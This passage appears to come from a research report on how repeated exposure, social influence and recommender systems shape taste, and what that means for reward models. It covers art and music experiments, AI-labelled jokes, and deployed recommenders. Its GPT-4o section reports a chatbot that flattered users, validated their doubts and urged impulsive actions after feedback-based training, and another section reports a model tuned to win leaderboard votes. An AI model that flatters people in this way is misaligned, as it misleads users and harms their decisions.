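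People may be especially likely to tire of art when they see it repeatedly. In a 1984 experiment that Smith describes, five showings raised people's ratings of Chinese characters they couldn't read but did not raise their ratings of abstract paintings. One proposed explanation is that paintings make people curious, and repeated short glimpses frustrate that curiosity.

### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

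Cutting studied whether everyday exposure shapes people's taste in art. The painter Gustave Caillebotte had collected works by his fellow Impressionists, and Cutting paired each of 66 pictures from his collection with a similar work by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books.

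One study asked 166 students which picture in each pair they liked better, and 59% of the time they chose the one that appeared more often in books. The preference was stronger when one picture appeared much more often than the other. The students said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, and those who had never taken an art history course had the same preference as those who had.

Publishers might simply reproduce the better pictures more often. To check this, Cutting tested children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more widely published picture 51% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that the published favorites lack an appeal that is obvious to everyone. But children may look for different qualities than adults do, and these children seemed to like bright colors.

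A further experiment provides better evidence because Cutting controlled the exposure. At the start of 21 lectures, students saw about a dozen pictures for two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, the lectures included the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. The 116 students who then compared the pairs chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for earlier students who had not seen the pictures in class.

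Three extra glimpses, totaling six seconds, apparently shifted the result by nine percentage points. Students made their choices 12 to 84 days after seeing the pictures, so the effect can last for weeks.

The comparison group was a class from two years earlier, not a randomly chosen part of the same class, so something else could have changed in the meantime. That seems unlikely, because a class from the year in between had almost the same preferences as the comparison class on the 25 pairs both judged.

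Cutting argues that exposure explains these results without assuming that people recognize quality. The lecture experiment shows that quality can't be the whole explanation, since preferences changed while the pictures stayed the same. But it doesn't rule out an effect of quality. Cutting had matched works by the same respected artists, so the pictures in each pair may have differed little in quality.

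### Whether exposure can reveal quality

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether exposure alone makes people like paintings more, even bad ones. The researchers used works by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom many critics despise, and little-known works by John Everett Millais, a respected 19th-century English painter. They chose Millais paintings with roughly the same subjects and colors as Kinkade's.

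Over seven weeks of classes, 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others and then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale, according to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013). The most frequent paintings appeared four or five times. A control group saw the paintings only when rating them, as explained in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*

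The more often students had seen a painting by Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly. (The Leeds announcement says that students came to like the Millais paintings more. Both accounts could be true if the rise was small enough to be due to chance.)

Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing helped students notice flaws in Kinkade's paintings, such as garish colors and hackneyed imagery. They compare the paintings to a badly made beer, which may seem fine at the first sip but not after a few glasses. On this view, exposure creates preferences and also gives people a chance to judge a work better than they could at first sight.

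The results have other possible explanations. If the students disliked Kinkade from the start, repetition may have strengthened that dislike, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where people move away from what they don't like. Meskin and colleagues reply that his paintings are not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean. Kinkade's paintings may also be more alike than Millais's, so students may have tired of them sooner. Because there was only one painter in each category, any difference between the two could explain the results. The label "bad" also came from critics and the researchers.

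Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose repeated exposure as a rough test of quality in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, a blog post about the experiment, on the idea that people should come to like bad art less and other art more. They had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings. Dropping him makes sense if the test works, but a supposedly bad painter whose work people come to like is the kind of case that could show it doesn't.

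It matters to developers whether people like something less because they are bored or because they have noticed a flaw. Boredom usually fades after a break, so a model could return to a joke or style later, and meanwhile it could still please new users. A flaw would probably still bother people after a break, and other users would eventually notice it too. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the same people to rate the paintings again after several months without seeing them.

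### Liking a picture and being moved by it

The result can also depend on the question researchers ask. Smith recruited 166 people online and showed them ten abstract paintings three times each, for three seconds at a time. The participants then rated those paintings and ten new ones from 1 to 5. About half rated how much they liked each painting, and the rest rated how much it moved them.

Repetition had no effect on average liking (2.97 for repeated paintings and 2.98 for new ones), but people found the repeated paintings less moving (2.96 compared with 3.19). Smith had chosen the 20 paintings whose ratings had risen most with repetition in an earlier experiment. Since liking did not rise this time, those earlier increases were probably mostly due to chance.

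A developer who asked only whether people liked a picture would have missed this loss. The same could happen with fiction or poetry if readers still find a style pleasant after it has stopped affecting them.

Smith also tested repeated exposure to surrealist landscapes made by the image generator DALL·E 2. In the first of two experiments, people were more likely to think a person had made an image if they had seen it before. The effect disappeared when Smith reran the experiment with a large sample, so the first result is weak evidence that familiarity makes AI images seem more human-made.

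### Songs with visible download counts

Exposure is easy to confuse with social influence, the effect of knowing what other people like. People hear a hit song more often than other songs, but they also know it's a hit. Cutting's lecture experiment tested exposure alone, because students saw the pictures without learning what anyone else thought of them. The Music Lab experiment tested only social influence.

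For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight "worlds," where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

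In the first version of the experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. The inequality was greater in the second version.

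The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads across worlds. For example, if a song got 5% of the downloads in one world, 3% in another and 1% in a third, the differences would be 2, 2 and 4 percentage points, for an average of 2.7. The differences between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the group without counts, and larger still in the second version.

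Quality still had some influence, if we measure it by a song's popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, no one could have predicted exactly which songs would succeed, however much they knew about either.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

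These experiments do not show that people's enjoyment of the songs changed. Visitors could take part only once, so repeated exposure had little chance to affect them. The counts may have influenced only which songs they tried. Suppose half of the people who hear either of two songs download it. If 60 visitors try the song with the higher count and 40 try the other, the first gains 30 downloads and the second 20, although nobody's taste has changed. In the second version, some of the extra inequality may also have come from people starting at the top of the list.

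The influence of earlier votes on later ones affects preference data from websites that display votes, such as the Reddit data used to train reward models for stories and jokes. Each post has only one voting history, and an early lucky vote can make a large difference to its total. A reward model can't predict that luck from the text. Large gaps between totals may also exaggerate how much more readers enjoyed one post than another. Developers can avoid much of this problem by hiding other people's votes until each person has chosen.

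### AI jokes over a single session

In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, Joshi (2025) concludes that repeated exposure increases people's appreciation of AI jokes. In the study, 174 online workers each rated 25 jokes from 1 to 5. The human jokes came from a published collection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote the AI jokes. Joshi randomly assigned the workers to six groups and compared their average ratings for the first seven jokes with those for the last seven.

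| Group | First seven jokes | Last seven jokes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human jokes only | 3.03 | 2.84 | −0.18 |
| AI jokes only | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.27 |
| Human and AI jokes, alternating | 2.90 | 3.06 | +0.16 |
| Human and AI jokes, random order | 3.22 | 3.56 | +0.34 |
| AI jokes, source hidden | 2.99 | 3.48 | +0.49 |
| AI jokes, source disclosed | 2.91 | 2.97 | +0.05 |

"Repeated exposure" here means reading a series of different jokes in one session. Nobody rated the same joke twice, so the results don't show whether people like an AI joke more or less when they see it again. They may show that people warm to a model's style as they read more of it, which is closer to using a chatbot. Most people saw the jokes in random order, so the rise in ratings is unlikely to be due to better jokes appearing later.

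Ratings of AI jokes rose least in the group that knew an AI had written them and most in the group that did not know. Joshi suggests that people were skeptical of AI humor at first and then came to appreciate it, but in that case the rise should have been largest among people who knew. People may instead have been getting used to the task or to the style of the jokes, although that doesn't explain why ratings of human jokes fell. With only about 30 people per group, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

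### The effect of an "AI-made" label

The last two groups in the table also show the effect of a label. Over all 25 jokes, people who did not know the source gave an average rating of 3.34, and those who knew gave 2.93. The gap was only 0.08 points on the first seven jokes but 0.51 on the last seven, so the label seems to have kept ratings from rising rather than lowered them from the start. Joshi reports that the overall difference was highly significant, but the calculation appears to treat each person's 25 ratings as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result.

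People's opinions of a work can therefore depend on where they think it came from, even if they can't identify the source by reading it. When Joshi asked people who weren't told the source to guess who had written the jokes, they were right only 43% of the time, despite being fairly confident. But *A funny companion* found no clear effect of such a label, so the effect on humor remains uncertain.

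The evidence is more consistent for visual art. In a study covered by The Decoder, people rated 30 AI-generated images, some labeled as made by humans and others as made by AI. They gave higher ratings in several categories to the images labeled as human work. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) lists many other studies in which people appreciated art less when they thought an AI had made it.

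The label may affect people's perception and empathy as well as their considered opinions. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which the label seemed to change how people saw even basic visual features. People also felt less empathy in response to a work if they believed a machine had created it, according to experiments described in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026).

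The way researchers ask about a preference can hide it. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* describes one experiment in which 250 people rated artworks on a scale and another in which 102 people chose between two works. Only the choices showed a reliable preference for human art. This gives some support for using comparisons to collect preference data.

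The AI label should have little effect on training when raters compare two outputs they know are both by AI, as long as it lowers their liking for both about equally. Problems arise when raters compare human work with AI work, or when they judge a model's outputs without knowing the source but users later learn it. In the second case, the ratings could overestimate how much users will enjoy the model's work.

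The effect of labeling art as AI-made may change over time. A researcher writing in Scientific American about three experiments with 100 people each argues that people learn to object morally to AI art over time rather than objecting automatically. To separate the effect of this learning from that of exposure, researchers could vary both the label and the number of times people see a work. If liking fell equally with and without the label, the label would not have caused the fall.

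### Ratings at first sight

People who supply preference data usually judge an output the first time they see it, while users may spend months encountering the jokes and phrases a model repeats. In the invented example at the start of this section, liking for a picture begins at 5, peaks at 6.3 and falls to 2 after 100 encounters. Suppose liking for a second picture stays at 4.5. People would prefer the first picture at first sight, and by a larger margin after ten encounters, but after 100 they would like it much less than the second. A reward model trained on ratings from either the first or the tenth encounter would still score the first picture higher.

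The experiments support the general concern. A few glimpses in class were enough to change which Impressionist paintings students preferred, and four or five showings made students like Kinkade's paintings less. But the experiments that repeated the same pictures showed each one at most five times, so they provide little evidence about the hundredth viewing. The effect of exposure can reverse with further repetition.

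These experiments also differ from everyday chatbot use. Cutting and Meskin's team followed students for weeks, but showed them paintings made by people. The students could not choose which pictures to see, while a chatbot user can ask for something different or stop using the chatbot. Joshi's and Smith's experiments used AI-made work, but each took place in a single short session.

A chatbot's users are also more likely to encounter the same style again than the same text. Cutting's results offer weak evidence that familiarity with one work can spread to others like it. Students said they recognized 9.4% of Edgar Degas's pictures of dancers, compared with 2.7% of all the pictures, and Cutting suspects that many had only seen similar dancers before. Because this result concerns recognition, it does not show whether liking or boredom spreads in the same way.

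Developers can't learn how exposure to a model's style changes what people like just by asking long-term users, because people who tire of the style may leave. Suppose 100 people start using a model and all rate its style 7 out of 10. After six months, half have tired of it, would now rate it 3, and have left. The other 50 still rate it 7, so the average among current users is still 7, but it would be 5 if the developers also asked those who left. They would learn more by randomly assigning people to models with different styles and asking everyone for ratings at regular intervals, including those who stop using their model.

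## What happened in deployed recommenders and chatbots

Companies that run recommenders often assign users at random to different versions, which lets researchers measure how recommendations change people's choices. Chatbot developers run similar tests but have published much less about the results. Most public evidence about chatbots therefore comes from company statements, users' complaints and comparisons of behavior before and after a change.

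### Recommendations at an online store

In August 2013, one of the largest retailers in North America tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyzes the behavior of 1,138,238 visitors. About three quarters of them saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel of products that people had either viewed or purchased along with the item on the page.

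Both types of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer kinds of products, and those based on purchases had the larger effect. The table compares visitors who saw purchase-based recommendations with visitors who saw none.

| | No recommendations | Recommendations based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases in the most popular subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of purchases in the five most popular subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
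| Other subcategories that shared customers with each of those five, on average | 36 | 52 |

The last row shows that customers combined the most popular kinds of products with a wider range of others, but many of them explored the same kinds. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, where recommenders led each person to new products but often sent different people to the same ones. Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared simulated customers who relied on recommendations to different degrees.

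The evidence about individual variety is weaker because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks. Across the whole store, individual variety did not clearly change. For movies, each person's purchases became more varied while total sales became more concentrated.

Less popular products also sold more with recommendations than without them. They lost market share only because sales of popular products grew faster. If a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 130, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 7.8%, even though more people bought it.

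The experiment barely tested the feedback loop that drives the simulations. The recommender retrained every three days on data from all of the website's visitors, most of whom saw no recommendations. If everyone had seen them, the recommender would have learned mainly from choices it had influenced, and sales might have become more concentrated over time.

### Better recommendations on Netflix

From February to April 2025, Netflix froze the recommendation system for some subscribers and gave others every improvement its engineers released. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups, which had 8.56 million subscribers in total.

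The improvements shifted viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Most of the shifted viewing went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalog hardly gained.

The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of plays and adding the squares. Ten equally popular titles give 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one title has half the plays and ten others have 5% each, the total is 0.275. The improvements reduced this measure by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

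Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how much data is available for each title. A recommender learns who likes a show from the people who have watched it, so it has little data on unpopular shows and tends to recommend hits instead. A better system needs less data to find the audience for a moderately popular show, but the least popular shows still have too few viewers for this to work.

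This finding is compatible with the retail experiment, which compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Netflix compared a newer system with a slightly older one. Recommendations could make viewing more concentrated than it would be without them, even if each improvement to the system reduces the concentration a little.

In an earlier Spotify experiment, some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and others received the most popular podcasts in their demographic group.

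| Experiment | Comparison | Variety for each person | Variety across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian retailer | Recommendations or none | No clear change | Fell |
| Podcasts on Spotify | Personalized or popular recommendations | Fell | Rose |
| Netflix | Newer or older system | More titles per person | Rose |

The podcast result is the opposite of the pattern Barlacchi and colleagues found when comparing simulated customers. If everyone gets the same popular podcasts, each person may hear a mix of subjects, but they all listen to similar things. Personalization gives each person more of one subject, and that subject differs from person to person. It is therefore misleading to ask whether recommenders narrow taste without saying what people would otherwise have seen.

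Random recommendations are another possible baseline. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly increase the variety of what people watch. The estimate comes from an economic model, which the researchers checked with a randomized experiment. People may ignore random suggestions, so a more varied list does not necessarily lead to more varied viewing.

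The Netflix experiment provides limited evidence about enjoyment. Subscribers with the newer system watched 0.37% more hours and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but they rated a slightly smaller share of the titles they played positively. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their first choices. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommendations improve viewing and variety.

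### Variety in music listening

Counting how many items people consume can miss how different the items are. Someone who listens equally to two Beatles songs gets the same Gini coefficient as someone who listens equally to a funk song and a Gregorian chant. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by representing each song as a list of 40 numbers, with similar numbers for songs that often appeared together in playlists.

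They averaged the numbers for all the songs a person had played, then scored the person by how close each song was to that average, using the cosine of the angle between them. A lower score means more varied listening. A person who plays one song over and over scores 1, while a person who splits their time evenly between two songs at right angles to each other scores 0.71, because each song is 45 degrees from the average.

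The researchers applied this measure to more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They separated the songs people had chosen themselves from those on radio stations and in playlists that Spotify had put together. For the vast majority, the songs they chose themselves were more varied. People whose listening had broadened over the previous year had also tended to move away from Spotify's selections.

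Spotify subscribers with varied listening were more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the Spotify average, compared with 5 points above it for those with the most varied listening.

These comparisons don't show that recommendations narrow listening or that variety keeps people subscribed. People may play a Spotify radio station when they want more of the same, and search for music themselves when they are curious. People who love music may also both listen more widely and stay subscribed longer. Anderson and colleagues discuss these possibilities and leave the question of cause open.

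In one randomized experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, researchers changed the order of songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s." When Spotify ranked songs by similarity to a person's past listening instead of by popularity, people with narrow listening played 26% more songs, and people with varied listening played 10% more. Both groups also skipped more songs.

Training a system on these results would push it toward offering similar songs, especially to people whose listening was already narrow. But the test lasted a week and measured plays and skips, so it can't show whether anyone's taste became narrower.

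Similarity between listeners also depends on how much they listen to. Suppose two people each pick artists at random from a catalog of 100. If each picks 10, they will share about one artist, or 5% of all the artists they picked between them. If each picks 50, they will share about 25, or 33%. Their similarity on this measure rises sharply even though their tastes haven't changed and no one has steered them.

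*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) studies people who started using Spotify. They listened to a wider range of music, which by itself would make their listening more alike. After correcting for this, the study found that their listening had become less alike, and the effect grew over time. The result covers everything that came with Spotify, including a huge searchable catalog, so it does not isolate the effect of recommendations.

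*Follow the guides* (2021) compares the histories of streaming users with the programs of popular French radio stations, an older source of recommendations. The stations repeated songs more than the users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. The paper also reports that human editors' playlists and algorithmic recommendations can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the listener.

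### Separating YouTube's influence from its users' choices

People may watch a long series of similar videos because YouTube recommended them, or because they wanted those videos anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate these two causes. They studied political videos because critics had accused YouTube of leading people toward extreme views.

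The researchers had browsing records from 87,988 Americans. They selected 125 viewing histories, most of them with many far-right videos, and assigned four automated accounts to each. All four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three followed simple rules:

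- watch the video at the top of the sidebar;
- watch a random video from the sidebar;
- watch a random video from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people chose for themselves. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos.

In a second experiment, accounts with a history of far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with longer histories.

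These results conflict with simulations in which a recommender keeps strengthening a person's existing interest, perhaps partly because YouTube does not always recommend the videos most similar to the last one. YouTube made major changes to its recommendations in 2019, before the researchers collected their data, so the results may not apply to earlier years.

The automated accounts in the experiment have no tastes that could change. The experiment shows what YouTube recommended to people with a certain viewing history, but not how years of its recommendations had shaped that history. Suppose a recommender gives someone a taste for extreme videos over five years and then starts recommending milder ones. The person's choices would now be more extreme than the recommendations, and in the experiment this difference would appear to come from the person's preferences.

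### When the effects of exposure persist

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did measure changes in people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts a person followed, newest first.

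People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved toward more conservative opinions on policy and current events. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. If the people who switched and those who didn't had started with the same average opinions, a random person from the first group would be more conservative than a random person from the second about 53% of the time. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

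Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for this difference is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following them after going back to the chronological feed, so they still saw their posts. Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had stayed with the default.

This experiment shows that a developer can't rule out a recommender's effect on users by turning it off and seeing no change in them. The same problem could arise with a chatbot's style if people keep a taste they acquired from it. But the experiment was about political opinions, and there is no comparable experiment on tastes in humor or prose.

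A Chinese video platform provides a clearer example of a feedback loop. In spring 2022, it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For one week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 others.

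The videos had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use of the app was 15% higher in the group with the boosted videos, and total use was 2% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the videos revealed an interest the recommender had missed. It had rarely shown some users anything involving celebrities, so it had little evidence that they would watch such videos. The researchers found that after these users responded to the reminders, the recommender showed them more videos about games and anime and fewer about books. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of celebrity fans.

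The changes in the feed were small. In the weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%, and the share about celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% to 2.04%. If the recommender had detected an interest in celebrities, celebrity videos would probably have gained more. People who stayed up later may simply have watched more games and anime, as night owls often do. Comparing recommendations at the same time of day would help test this explanation.

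Users also became more likely to play recommended videos in nearly every category. As in the economic model of people discovering fixed tastes, the data can't show whether the system found interests users already had or created new ones.

This experiment confirms that a brief, random change in what people see can affect a real recommender for weeks, but not that a small difference keeps growing, as it does in some simulations. The effect on total use was no longer detectable after about six weeks, and the effect on late-night use had shrunk by about three quarters by the end.

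### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of a chatbot going wrong because of user feedback. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

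OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including measures of correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

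In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the honest answer 7 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 60% | 7.4 | 7.8 |

The main signal still favors honesty in every row, but training would reinforce flattery in the last one. Prolific's data suggest that people only slightly prefer flattering answers in any one comparison, but training can amplify that preference, as it can raters' preference for familiar text.

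### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

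The test with users counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, side-by-side preferences, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up responses, so good results on that measure were not independent evidence of quality. More participants would not have fixed this problem, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier that week, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that pleases someone on the first day may seem insincere after a week. It may also keep pleasing them while leading them to make bad decisions, and even a long test of satisfaction would miss that harm.

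OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It withdrew the whole update, not just the new feedback signal.

Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It could separate the effects of the changes by training versions that each leave one out and comparing how much they flatter people, but its public statements contain no such comparison.

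After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior stop a release even when user tests look good. This gives more power to expert testers, whose taste can differ from the public's. Overruling users is easier to defend for sycophancy than for humor, because experts can object to false praise on the grounds that it is false, whereas their objection to a joke may only reflect a different sense of humor.

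### The removal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested on Reddit and other websites. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth and described the new model as cold. Some had come to see GPT-4o as a friend. Within days, OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers.

OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o in April because it was too agreeable, then faced protests in August from people who missed the model's friendly manner. This suggests that users wanted different things. The protesters may not have wanted flattery, since a model can be warm without agreeing with everything a person says.

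The protests also don't show how many people preferred GPT-4o, because people who liked GPT-5 better had no reason to complain. In April, OpenAI had reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose 2% of them strongly preferred GPT-4o, 10% mildly preferred GPT-5, and the rest didn't care. If one in every 1,000 of the first group posted a complaint, OpenAI would see 10,000 complaints and hardly any praise, even though five times as many people preferred GPT-5.

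Even the protesters may not all have preferred GPT-4o's style. Some had used it for more than a year, and familiarity can make people like something more. Others may have resented losing a model without warning or having to rewrite instructions that had worked well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that a fault on the first day had made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI could have separated taste from these causes by showing people unlabeled answers from both models.

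In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share of 500 million people would be 500,000, so a rare preference can still matter to many people.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o. Only subscribers could choose it, and it wasn't the default, so the figure leaves out people who would have liked it but couldn't select it or didn't bother to. Some of its fans may also have left after the first removal. The protests, however, overrepresent people with strong feelings.

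### A choice of personalities

OpenAI had promised a choice of several personalities before it released GPT-5, writing in its first statement about the April update that "a single default can't capture every preference." GPT-5 launched with four alternatives to the standard personality, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, the company revised and expanded the list, which then included friendly, candid and quirky styles.

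These settings are evidence that OpenAI expects people's tastes to differ, but not of how much they differ, because a company might add them to calm critics or to make its product seem more personal. Figures on how many people use each setting would help, but most people never change default settings in any software. A person who keeps the standard personality may like it best or may not know there are others.

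A better test would give each new user a randomly chosen personality and let them switch at any time. If most people switched to the same one, their taste would be largely shared. If people settled on different ones regardless of where they started, that would point to stable disagreement. If most stayed with their first one, it could mean they had grown to like it, didn't care, or hadn't noticed the setting. Asking them to try the alternatives would help distinguish these explanations.

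### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

A company can also tune a model to please the voters on a public leaderboard. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had an excellent rating on LMArena, where it ranked second. But the version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the rating was for an experimental chat version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimized for human preference. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers, and changed its rules to prevent similar confusion. Many of the experimental model's answers were long, excited and full of emoji. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

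The dispute was partly about honesty, since people who saw the ranking could easily assume that it applied to the model they were downloading. It was also about what the votes measured. Voters chose the experimental model's answers based on first impressions, and their votes didn't record how they would feel about its style after months of use.

Comparing the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the experimental version may also have been better in other ways. Meta did not publish exactly how the versions differed. A fair test would have the same model answer the same questions in two styles.

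LMArena had already developed a statistical adjustment for style, which it later made part of its standard ranking. The adjustment adds terms for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and usually writes longer answers. If the extra length alone would win 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, A's chance of winning after the adjustment would be only 53%.

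This adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but it can also remove credit that a model deserves. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and some readers simply like lists. Designers can't distinguish these cases from padding using only data on length and votes. The adjustment also covers only the features its designers chose to measure, much as Larson's filter for laughter missed some emoji. A developer who can no longer gain votes with longer answers could still try flattery or jokes.

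Developers deciding what to build may find it more useful to see the rankings both with and without the adjustment for style than to decide which is correct. If a model does much better without the adjustment, its appeal depends heavily on its style, and the people who will use it every day may not share the voters' taste in style.

### Chatbot words in human language

If exposure to chatbots changes people's taste, the change might show up in how they write and speak. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "delve" and several other words that the chatbot used unusually often became much more common in scientific papers. Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that researchers had used language models to help write at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

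That increase is weak evidence about human taste, because chatbots may have written the words themselves. Speech is better evidence. Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts and found that people also used some of ChatGPT's characteristic words more often after its release.

There are several ways this could have happened without chatbots changing anyone's vocabulary:

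- Speakers may have read from scripts or slides that a chatbot helped to write.
- Some of the words may already have been becoming more popular, which could also be why chatbots used them so much.
- The mix of speakers and subjects may have changed, especially as more people began to talk about AI.

Researchers can check for an existing trend by looking at earlier years and at similar words that chatbots don't favor. Unscripted conversations make the first explanation less likely, though podcast hosts often prepare notes. But almost everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, and people who avoid chatbots still read text by people who use them, so researchers have no comparable group of English speakers who were never exposed to it.

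People can use a word more often without liking it. They pick up words from colleagues without noticing, and may drop them once they notice. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in research abstracts in 2024, soon after people began to point to it as a sign of AI writing. Some authors may have tired of the word, while others may have liked it as much as before but worried about what readers would think. Some may have edited it out of text that a chatbot had written.

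An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to work for several months with chatbots that favor different words, then record them in conversation to see whether the words had entered their speech. They could also ask people to rate passages with and without those words to see whether they had come to like them.

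## Tests of methods that serve more than one taste

A menu of personalities offers users a few styles that the developer chose. A personalized reward model instead uses each user's choices to estimate what that user likes. Developers can then use its scores to pick outputs for that person or to train a model to produce them.

### Shared features and personal weights

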